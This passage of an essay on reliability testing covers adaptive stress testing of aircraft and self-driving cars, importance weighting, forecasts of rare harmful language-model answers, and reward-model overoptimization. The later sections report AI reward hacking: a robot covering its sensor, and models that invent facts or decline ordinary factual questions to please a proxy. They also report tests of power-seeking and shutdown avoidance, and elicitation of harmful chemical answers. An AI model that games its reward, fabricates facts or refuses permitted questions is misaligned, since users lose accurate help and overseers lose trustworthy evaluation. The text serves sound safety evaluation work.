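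NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results Anthropic had reported. It also called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections urgently, given how quickly AI tools for analysis are improving.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), written before the joint statement, argues that such discoveries strengthen the field. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, writes that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and the field's ability to adapt, not from the absence of attacks. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

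Her standard is a good one, but the affected systems had presumably met it for years. They had withstood scrutiny by the analysts of the time, which could not show what a different kind of analyst would find. Goldwasser recommends choosing key sizes and other parameters that leave a margin for better attacks by AI. This would help against an attack like the one on HAWK, but not against one like the attack on SIKE, which would require a replacement based on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

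## Collision avoidance and self-driving cars, tested by automated search

Engineers can use a search algorithm to find the weak points of a collision avoidance system or a self-driving car, then use records of how people fly and drive to work out how often those weak points would matter in service. This works because pilots and drivers rarely look for a system's weak points, as someone attacking a cipher would. A driver cuts in front of a self-driving truck to get into the lane, whether or not the truck's software handles the maneuver badly.

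### Near-collisions between aircraft

Large airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes tests of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing system, TCAS. The researchers looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

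In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the parts of a simulation that would otherwise vary at random, called disturbances. Here it controlled the pilots' maneuvers when they were not following an instruction. An encounter model based on radar data from the whole US airspace gave the probability of each maneuver.

At each step, the algorithm's reward was the logarithm of the probability of the chosen maneuver, so rarer maneuvers scored lower. At the end it received a bonus for a near-collision, or a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if there was none. Adding logarithms ranks sequences in the same order as multiplying probabilities, so the best-scoring near-collision was the most likely one. The search would have been much less useful without the probability term, because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can always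 swerve into your lane too late for you to avoid it.

The team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, simulating each one 2,000 times, and found near-collisions in 18. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. In several cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the now-lower aircraft up toward the other. The team also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another and were told to follow the same climb rate, so they never separated. The ACAS X developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

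The 18 percent is the share of searches that succeeded, not a failure rate, and the searches started from positions the team had chosen as likely to lead to trouble. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in 0.017 percent of about 6 million ordinary simulated encounters, about 20 percent fewer than TCAS. When a search found nothing, the team could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the algorithm had missed something.

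The probabilities also depended on the encounter model. Some near-collisions involved a pilot suddenly diving or climbing toward the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these maneuvers even less likely than the model implied, because real pilots would already have received a traffic alert, which the simulation did not include.

Engineers have since used the method on flight management systems, self-driving vehicles and language models, according to the review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), which also warns that such tests can't guarantee safety. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. As a simulated car merged in front of the truck, the algorithm added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. Random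 errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the algorithm caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs.

A second method, which repeatedly retrained a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, fewer than adaptive stress testing. But these collisions were more varied and much more likely under the assumed distribution of errors, while adaptive stress testing had settled on a single pattern. The result also depended on the search settings. In preliminary trials, changing only the learning rate, which controls how much the algorithm adjusts after each batch of experience, reduced the share of runs with collisions from 96 percent to 3 percent.

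### Importance weighting

A guide from the Stanford AI Lab lists three possible aims for such a search: to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, or to estimate the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing pursues the second. For the third, engineers can use importance weighting. They make failures common in the test, then count each one as a fraction of a failure:

weight = probability in the field ÷ probability in the test

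estimated field rate = sum of the weights of all failures ÷ number of test runs

Suppose a self-driving car crashes whenever another driver cuts in and then brakes hard. In ordinary traffic, a driver cuts in once per 10,000 miles and brakes hard after 1 in 100 cut-ins, so the sequence happens once per million miles. Engineers simulate one-mile runs in which a driver cuts in on 1 run in 10 and brakes hard after 1 in 10 cut-ins, so the sequence happens in 1 percent of runs. Each simulated crash therefore has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.0001.

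In 10,000 runs the car crashes about 100 times. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.000001, or one crash per million miles, which is the right rate. In ordinary driving, the engineers would need about 100 million miles to see as many crashes.

The researchers could calculate the weight without knowing the crash rate, because they only needed to know how often drivers cut in and brake. The test then showed how the car responded.

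The weights also show which failures matter most. Suppose the test produced another 100 crashes involving a driver on the wrong side of the road, which happens once per billion miles in the field. Each would have a weight of 0.0000001. The first kind of crash would be 1,000 times as common in service as this one, even though the test produced 100 of each.

### Hostile traffic with a known crash rate

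In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance weighting with simulated traffic that a neural network made more dangerous. Most of the time, the simulated cars followed models of ordinary driving based on recordings from Michigan. When a crash became possible within about a second, the network set the probability that the most threatening car would make a hostile maneuver, such as cutting in.

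Such a network is hard to train because most moments in traffic have no effect on whether anyone crashes. The team's method, dense reinforcement learning, discards those moments and trains on the rest. In one experiment this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. When trained on all the data, it made no progress. For the weighted tests, the team rewarded the network for making the estimated crash rate more precise, not for causing as many crashes as possible.

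On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about once in 6 million runs of 400 meters in ordinary traffic and about once in 310 runs in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the two tests agreed within their margins of error, overall and for each type of crash. Reaching a chosen level of precision took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in the hostile traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

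Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the hostile traffic, but the saving was smaller than that because some crashes had much larger weights than others, which made the total less precise. The reported figures imply that the team needed about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic but about 290 in hostile traffic to estimate the crash rate with the same precision.

The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic to its software. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic, so the test was more than 100,000 times faster. However, they had simplified the traffic models for these tests, so the speed-up measured in simulation is a better guide to what the method can do in realistic traffic.

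### Failures the test never reaches

Importance weighting gives the right answer on average only if the test has some chance of producing every field situation that could cause a failure. If simulated drivers never run red lights, for example, the estimate will leave out the crashes caused by running them, however the results are weighted.

A very small chance satisfies this condition but may not be useful in practice. Suppose a dangerous sequence occurs once per million miles in the field but only once per 100 million runs in the test. Each resulting crash has a weight of 100. In 10,000 runs, the engineers will almost certainly see no such crash and estimate a rate of zero. If they do see one, they will estimate one crash per 100 miles, which is 10,000 times too high. These errors cancel out over many repetitions of the test, but the engineers will probably run it only once. *Rare Event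 Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in estimates of rare language-model outputs.

A search that adapts as it runs can create such gaps. In one version, Feng and colleagues trained the network only on traffic it was controlling. Once the network stopped trying a maneuver, the data no longer included crashes that maneuver might cause, and the final test underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the training data from traffic with a constant 1 percent chance of a hostile maneuver at critical moments. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives a mathematical example with three separate failure regions, where one adaptive method missed the third and gave a biased estimate.

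### Where the field probabilities come from

The weights also require a realistic model of ordinary traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, the most thorough recent test of this approach. The companion paper, *Part I* (2026), explains how they built the traffic model.

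Recordings of everyday driving contain too few crashes to show how people cause them. The team therefore gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a short time. They adjusted the probabilities of different errors and reran the simulation until its crashes resembled real ones. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The rates agree partly because the team used crash statistics to adjust the errors. The data show how people drive around one another, and people may drive differently around a car with no driver.

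The team ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban course and estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found that it could get stuck in a roundabout after replanning its path around another vehicle, and its developers then fixed the fault. But the team gave the software the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out crashes that would happen because the software failed to detect something.

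There is little need for importance weighting when testing a car this unsafe, since it would crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic. A car as safe as a human driver would take about 10 million miles to crash that many times, so the method would save far more time in testing it.

Engineers sometimes have to assume the field probabilities. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which describes adaptive stress testing for ships, notes that these probabilities can come from data or expert judgment. Warner and colleagues chose a distribution meant to be at least as bad as the errors of any acceptable sensor, so they did not have to measure a real sensor. A collision rate weighted by that distribution would describe a hypothetical sensor at the edge of the specification.

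Field probabilities can depend on the situation, since drivers respond to the cars around them, but they must not depend on which maneuvers would make the car fail. Autoware often didn't yield to aggressive drivers entering a roundabout until the drivers were already in its path. A fraudster who knew this could stage a crash on every trip, and weights based on traffic records would then be far too low for that kind of crash.

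### When the field load is an optimizer

Suppose the cleaning robot's designers run a search 10,000 times, and in 100 runs the robot covers the dirt sensor with a cloth. The probability in the test is 1 percent. To calculate a weight, the designers also need the probability that a later and stronger system will cover the sensor. They have no equivalent of traffic records for this, because the later system's training will favor high-scoring actions, however rare they were before. The designers can only guess the missing probability:

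| Assumed chance that the later system covers the sensor | Weight of each failure | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 2 | 50 | 1 in 2 |
| Certain | 100 | Every run |

In the traffic example, the engineers knew how often drivers cut in and brake, and they used the test to find out whether the car would crash. For the robot, covering the sensor is itself the failure, so the designers would have to know the failure rate before they could estimate it, and if they assumed a rate, the calculation would just return it.

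Testers could instead count how often today's robot covers the sensor, but that would be a poor substitute because Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that behavior sometimes changed suddenly as capability increased.

Fixing one failure can also change how likely others are. If the robot's designers make sure it gains no reward by covering the sensor, it may start pushing dirt out of the sensor's range instead. By contrast, teaching a car to handle drivers who cut in won't lead other drivers to run more red lights.

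Importance weighting can still work for a finished AI model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies it to rare outputs of a language model, such as harmful answers, by sampling from an altered version that produces them more often. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, so researchers can calculate each sample's weight by dividing its probability under the original model by its probability under the altered one. The estimate applies to that model and those prompts, and further training could change it.

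Before using adaptive stress testing on an objective, developers should drop the probability term and search for exploits that score well, however strange the actions required. A search that penalized unlikely actions would rank covering the sensor with a cloth near the bottom, even though an optimizer would favor it.

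## Language models and classifiers tested by many more trials

Software developers can often accelerate a test more easily by running more trials than by making each trial harsher, since a computer can repeat a task thousands of times without wearing anything out. If the extra trials resemble ordinary use, the results help predict what will happen when many people use the system for a long time. They are much less useful for predicting what a more capable optimizer would find.

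### Three ways to accelerate a test of an AI system

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of acceleration. Use-rate acceleration means running more task cycles, such as driving a self-driving car 200 miles a day instead of 20. Input-data acceleration means giving the system harder inputs, such as noisy images, deliberately corrupted data, or photographs of identical twins for a facial recognition program. Environment acceleration means running the system in conditions its training data did not cover. The paper leaves out aging, the process that heat speeds up in electronics, because software usually doesn't age.

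Hong and colleagues say the key step is to model the acceleration factor, which connects the test result to normal use. This is easy for the car, because driving ten times as far each day gives a factor of 10 if a mile in the test is as risky as a mile in service. It is much harder for the twins. A program that confuses 5 percent of twins will confuse far fewer strangers, but there is no equivalent of the Arrhenius formula for calculating how many.

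Pan and colleagues, who adapt reliability methods to AI, adopt the same three kinds and add that engineers must reinterpret some familiar terms. A repair may mean retraining a model or tightening its permissions. Exposure, the amount of use during which failures could occur, may mean miles, hours of work or calls to software tools. They show why exposure matters with California records of disengagements, which are events where a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode. Over two years Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox reported 58, but Waymo's cars had driven so much farther that Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high.

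### An accelerated test of an image classifier

Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, describe a laboratory test by Faddi and colleagues that used the second kind of acceleration. Faddi's team trained a neural network on 50,000 small color images to sort them into ten classes, stopping when it reached a set accuracy, for example 70 percent. They then altered images it had not seen, using two standard attacks that calculate which small changes to the pixels are most likely to make the network err. The team drew the size of the changes at random from a range between 0 and 1, tested the network on a mixture of clean and altered images, retrained it on the mixture and repeated the process for about 30 rounds.

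Accuracy fell under the first attacks, then recovered and improved as the network trained on altered images. Pan and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the number of misclassified images in each round. They reported that these models tracked the failures better when they included the size of the changes, the mix of attacks and the learning rate.

Neither account uses these failures to estimate a failure rate for ordinary images. There was little need to, because a network with 70 percent accuracy gets 3 in 10 ordinary images wrong, and those errors can be counted directly. The test was closer to HALT than to an accelerated life test. As with a repaired scoring rule, the improvement is good evidence of resistance to the two attacks used in retraining and weaker evidence of resistance to others.

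Researchers have also applied lifetime statistics to language models. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 work by Li, Krishnan and Padman that treats a conversation somewhat like the life of a product. The failure is the first answer inconsistent with earlier ones, and the stress is a user who keeps pushing the model to change its answer. Abrupt changes of meaning during the conversation sharply raised the risk of failure. This kind of analysis predicts when a model will fail under a particular kind of pressure, which again differs from predicting how often it will fail in ordinary use.

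### What a test without failures can establish

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 trials that closely resemble normal use and sees no failures. If each trial independently has a probability p of failing, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of approximately 3/n, or 3 in 100,000 in this case. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent.

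| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The test cannot rule out 30,000 failures, though there may be none. A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day could reach that number within 24 hours.

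Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe the same difficulty differently in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge of a program's failure rate and watches it run without failure for a time t0, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t0/(t0 + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of surviving another 9,000. To have a 50 percent chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

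A shorter test could be enough for an observer who starts with good reasons for confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini show that most of the final confidence would then come from those reasons. In their example, an observer who can test a program for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will typically run for a million hours without failing must more or less believe this already.

### Why engineers cannot test software to extreme reliability

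Some software has to be far more reliable than any feasible test can demonstrate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) give the example of an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must be no more than 1 in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

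Finding and fixing bugs doesn't remove the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first bug was fixed, but on only 0.08 percent after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. At 10 inputs per second, however, the engineers would need about 340,000 years to find the last bug, because it would so rarely cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

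Butler and Finelli also considered running the tests faster than real time. This can work for a program that receives one input a month in service but can process each in a tenth of a second. Sixteen days of testing would then cover more than a million years of service. But a flight control system receives at least 10 inputs a second, which leaves little idle time to remove. Even if a system received one input a minute and was tested 1,000 times faster than in service, finding the last necessary bug in the same program would take 42 years.

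A wing's designers avoid this problem by testing at a higher load than the wing will meet. Littlewood and Strigini explain why software engineers usually can't. Surviving a large load implies surviving a smaller one only if there is an identifiable stress and the system responds to it continuously. Software normally meets neither condition. It fails on specific combinations of events, so a program that handles a million requests a second may still fail on one request containing an unexpected date. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regarded stress testing of software mainly as a way to find bugs, not to measure reliability.

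Computers have become much faster since 1993, and *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their earlier paper, acknowledges that engineers can now simulate far more operation. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. If that program recognizes only half of all failures, 100,000 trials with no reported failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 6 in 100,000 instead of 3 in 100,000.

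A poor judge can do much more damage to a test of an AI objective. If developers judged each attempt by the scoring rule itself, they could run a billion trials and record no failures, however often the system cheated.

### Forecasting rare answers from near misses

Counting failures doesn't distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues get more information from each query by estimating how close it came to causing a failure. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the next attempt. The paper calls the probability that a query produces a given unwanted behavior the query's elicitation probability. Similarly, when none of the light-emitting diodes they were testing had failed, engineers measured how much the diodes had dimmed.

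Researchers can estimate this probability by asking the model the same question many times. They can calculate the probability of one exact answer with much less computation, using the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

Much of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the highest probability will typically be near the level that only 1 query in 1,000 exceeds. To predict the highest among 100,000 queries, researchers need the level that only 1 in 100,000 exceeds. A sample of 1,000 will probably contain no query above that level, so they have to extrapolate.

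Jones and colleagues do this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in large samples. Suppose we draw many large samples and keep only the largest value from each. For a wide range of starting distributions, these largest values, suitably rescaled, approach one of three known distributions. The researchers assume that theirs approach the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), where ln is the natural logarithm. Among high scores, the share of queries above a given score should then fall by the same factor with each equal step upward. This gives a simple law:

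−ln p(n) = C × n^(−d)

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability that 1 query in n exceeds, and C and d are constants. Under this law, the score is linear in the logarithm of n, and the researchers fit the line to the 10 highest scores in their sample.

In a made-up example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and that −ln p(n) shrinks by 30 percent whenever n grows tenfold.

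| Number of queries | Typical elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 870 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 million | 1 in 28 |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. From the trend among the worst queries, the developer could still predict that a much larger set would contain some with a substantial chance of causing one.

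The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one query produces a harmful answer when users ask each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If 100,000 queries each had a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one would do so about 86 percent of the time.

The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation probabilities will follow the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues motivate this assumption by analogy with language model training, where prediction error falls as a power of the compute used. Picking the worst of many queries is also a kind of optimization, so they expected it to follow a similar law. This makes the assumption plausible, but the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts were.

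### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared each forecast with the measured value.

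A rival method, which they call the log-normal method, assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve. It uses every query in the sample, including the many harmless ones, instead of only the top 10. The paper reports average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors. A factor of 10 means that a typical forecast was 10 times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
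|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful answer | About 50 | About 240 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a harmful keyword | About 6 | About 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from a sample of 1,000 | About 20 | About 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | About 11 | About 13,000 |

An average error of 50 is large, but 72 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the truth, so a minority must have missed by much more. Larger samples helped, with 86 percent of forecasts within a factor of 10 when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the rival method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

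Counting only one exact sentence as a failure misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched each for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts for the worst of up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. When no query in the sample worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did, they predicted this 75 percent of the time. The keyword was an imperfect test, because a model can mention an ingredient without giving usable instructions.

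The last row of the table comes from tests without hostile users. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyze data for existing policies or create new ones that would fundamentally shape the agency's approach. The researchers counted the second choice as power-seeking, which is debatable, and they acknowledge that such answers may not reflect what a model would do in more open-ended settings. The forecasts still show that the method can work for a behavior that users are not trying to provoke.

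Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to about 1,000 times beyond the sample, and never for more than 500,000 queries. Their suggestion that forecasts for billions would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph seems too optimistic, because a step from 100,000 queries to a billion is a factor of 10,000, larger than any they tested, and each line depends on just 10 points. Similarly, rival formulas for chip insulators agreed where engineers had data but differed enormously beyond it. Butler and Finelli warned more generally that a model accurate at moderate reliability may not be accurate at extreme reliability, where nobody can run an experiment to check it.

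### The weakest link in a longer chain

Materials engineers use similar mathematics to explain why a long fiber usually breaks under a smaller load than a short one of the same material. A fiber breaks at its worst flaw, and a longer fiber is more likely to contain a very bad one. If strength follows a Weibull distribution, one of the standard lifetime models that Hong and colleagues describe, typical strength falls as a power of the length.

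The law for rare answers has the same form. The model's strength against one query corresponds to −ln p, which is large when a bad answer is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. The number of queries corresponds to the fiber's length, and the worst query to its weakest point. In the example above, the model behaves like a fiber that loses 30 percent of its strength each time its length increases tenfold.

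Engineers can use short fibers to predict the strength of long ones only if both contain the same kinds of flaws in the same proportions. Similarly, the forecasts require the queries in use to come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes. They note that real attackers may adapt their questions to the model's answers, and that people may start using a model for new purposes as they learn what it can do.

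### More trials and more skill

One of the paper's experiments changed the attacker, comparing queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with queries written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wanted to know which model would find the more dangerous query for the same money, assuming that Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. Each model had its own line. In one example, Sonnet's queries started out more dangerous, and the danger rose faster as the number of queries increased, but Haiku was still the better choice because the same budget bought ten times as many queries.

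Across 223 comparisons, the forecasts were right about which model was better 63 percent of the time. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54 percent of the time, so the forecasts were a modest success. Their accuracy rose to 79 percent when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

Many attempts can thus make up for limited skill, so it is worth testing against an unskilled attacker with a large budget. But the researchers could forecast Sonnet's results only because they had a sample of Sonnet's queries. They could have used Haiku's line alone to estimate how dangerous Haiku's next 50,000 queries were likely to be, but not to find the height or slope of Sonnet's line.

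The cleaning robot shows the same difference. If its designers watched a robot without an arm for a billion hours and never saw it cover the dirt sensor, they could set an upper bound of about 3 times in a billion hours. That bound would be correct for the robot they watched, but it would not apply to a robot with an arm. Suppose they add the arm but let the robot act at random, and it covers the sensor in 1 run in 10 million. They could then predict that it would do so about 10 times in 100 million random runs, but a robot trained on the score might cover the sensor in nearly every run.

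More trials increase one part of search strength, the budget, but they don't increase an optimizer's skill or give it new actions. A developer with a finished model and a representative sample of queries can therefore forecast reasonably well how the model will behave under somewhat heavier use by similar people. To forecast what a more capable optimizer would do to an objective, the developer would need a sample of that optimizer's attempts, or evidence of how exploits change as optimizers improve.

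## Reward models under increasing optimization

A chip engineer predicts how long an insulator will last at normal voltage with a formula that relates lifetime to stress. To predict how an objective will hold up under a stronger optimizer, an AI developer needs a similar formula that relates the quality of the results to the amount of optimization. Researchers have fitted such formulas for reward models, a common kind of objective in AI training. Each formula works fairly well for one search method but doesn't apply to another. In other settings, agents have switched abruptly to an exploit once they became capable enough.

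### A large model in place of human judges

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train the reward model to predict those choices, and then optimize the language model to earn high scores. If they optimize it far enough, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. To measure it, researchers would have to keep asking people to judge new answers, which is slow and expensive.

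Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using another model in place of the people. They worked with GPT-3 models, which are now many generations old. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

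The experiments used two optimizers. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The language model doesn't change. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, so each round of attempts builds on the last.

The paper lists the answers that best-of-n selection with a small proxy chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

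| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The program picked the right answer from 10 candidates, but from 100 it wrongly picked a tornado. The gold model also made a mistake by scoring the pothole above the sponge. Its scores count as true quality only because the experiment defines them that way. The gold score varies erratically for a single question, but its average over many questions rose smoothly, peaked and then fell as optimization increased.

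### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by how far it had moved the language model's behavior. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of an answer under the optimized model with its probability under the original one. It is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over many answers from the optimized model and measured in nats. It is zero if nothing has changed, and about 6.9 nats if every answer the optimized model gives has become 1,000 times as likely.

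The researchers set d = √KL and found that the gold score, counted from where the original model started, followed a different formula for each optimizer:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how much the first steps of optimization improve true quality, and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes that improvement. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

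As the proxies grew, β fell for both optimizers, so larger proxies withstood more optimization. The coefficients changed smoothly, each by roughly the same amount for every tenfold increase in proxy size, except that for reinforcement learning a single value of α fit every size. The team could use these trends to predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes. Adding training data had a less regular effect, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

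Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n formula the way engineers test a model of a wing. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, then ran selection with up to 60,000, and it predicted the new gold scores well. Although n increased sixtyfold, d increased only from about 2.4 to 3.2, because KL grows with the logarithm of n.

The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is encouraging for testing an objective with a weaker model than the one that will eventually use it, but the team compared only two sizes.

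The paper attributes the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, and optimization will then produce answers that are longer than is useful. None of the models was capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model. The paper says that its trends may no longer hold once models can do that, and advises caution in extrapolating them.

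### How hard best-of-n selection can push

The KL divergence of best-of-n selection from ordinary sampling is log n − (n−1)/n. To derive this, each possible answer is given a rank u by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank, and selecting the best of n answers multiplies the probability density at rank u by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers.

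For n = 1,000, the formula gives about 5.9 nats. Reaching 100 nats would take about 7 × 10^43 answers to each question, which a computer writing a billion answers a second would need more than 10^27 years to produce. Even that many answers may not be enough, because Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives only an upper limit. If a model can give just two equally likely answers, selection can't move it by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

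Reinforcement learning easily reaches much larger KL divergences than best-of-n selection, which therefore can't apply enough load to serve as a proof test for it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran both optimizers against the same reward models. Selection from 256 answers reached at most 4.5 nats, while reinforcement learning reached as many as 64. By the end of reinforcement learning with one pairing of language model and proxy, attractive formatting accounted for 35 percent of the proxy score that the gold models did not support. Formatting contributed nothing to this unsupported score under best-of-n selection or after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, so the amount of optimization may have mattered as much as the method.

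Wang and colleagues also found that the exploit a language model learned depended on the proxy reward model. A language model trained against a reward model that favored confident details invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97 percent of trials, up from 83 percent. Another reward model favored shows of diligence, and the language model trained against it failed to answer 98 percent of ordinary factual questions, up from 21 percent. It typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

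Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, and they warned against using KL to compare different optimizers. Some changes in behavior increase KL without affecting the score. This means 64 nats can't be treated as a load about 14 times as heavy as 4.5 nats.

KL divergence measures how far a model's behavior has moved, but not whether it has moved toward a flaw in the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. Suppose a model chooses among three equally likely answers, all worthless, and the proxy mistakenly awards a point to the second. One change to the model raises the first answer's probability to 70 percent. This moves the model by 0.280 nats but lowers the second answer's probability to 15 percent, so the model exploits the mistake less. Another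 change moves the model by only 0.013 nats but raises the second answer's probability to 40 percent, so the model exploits the mistake more.

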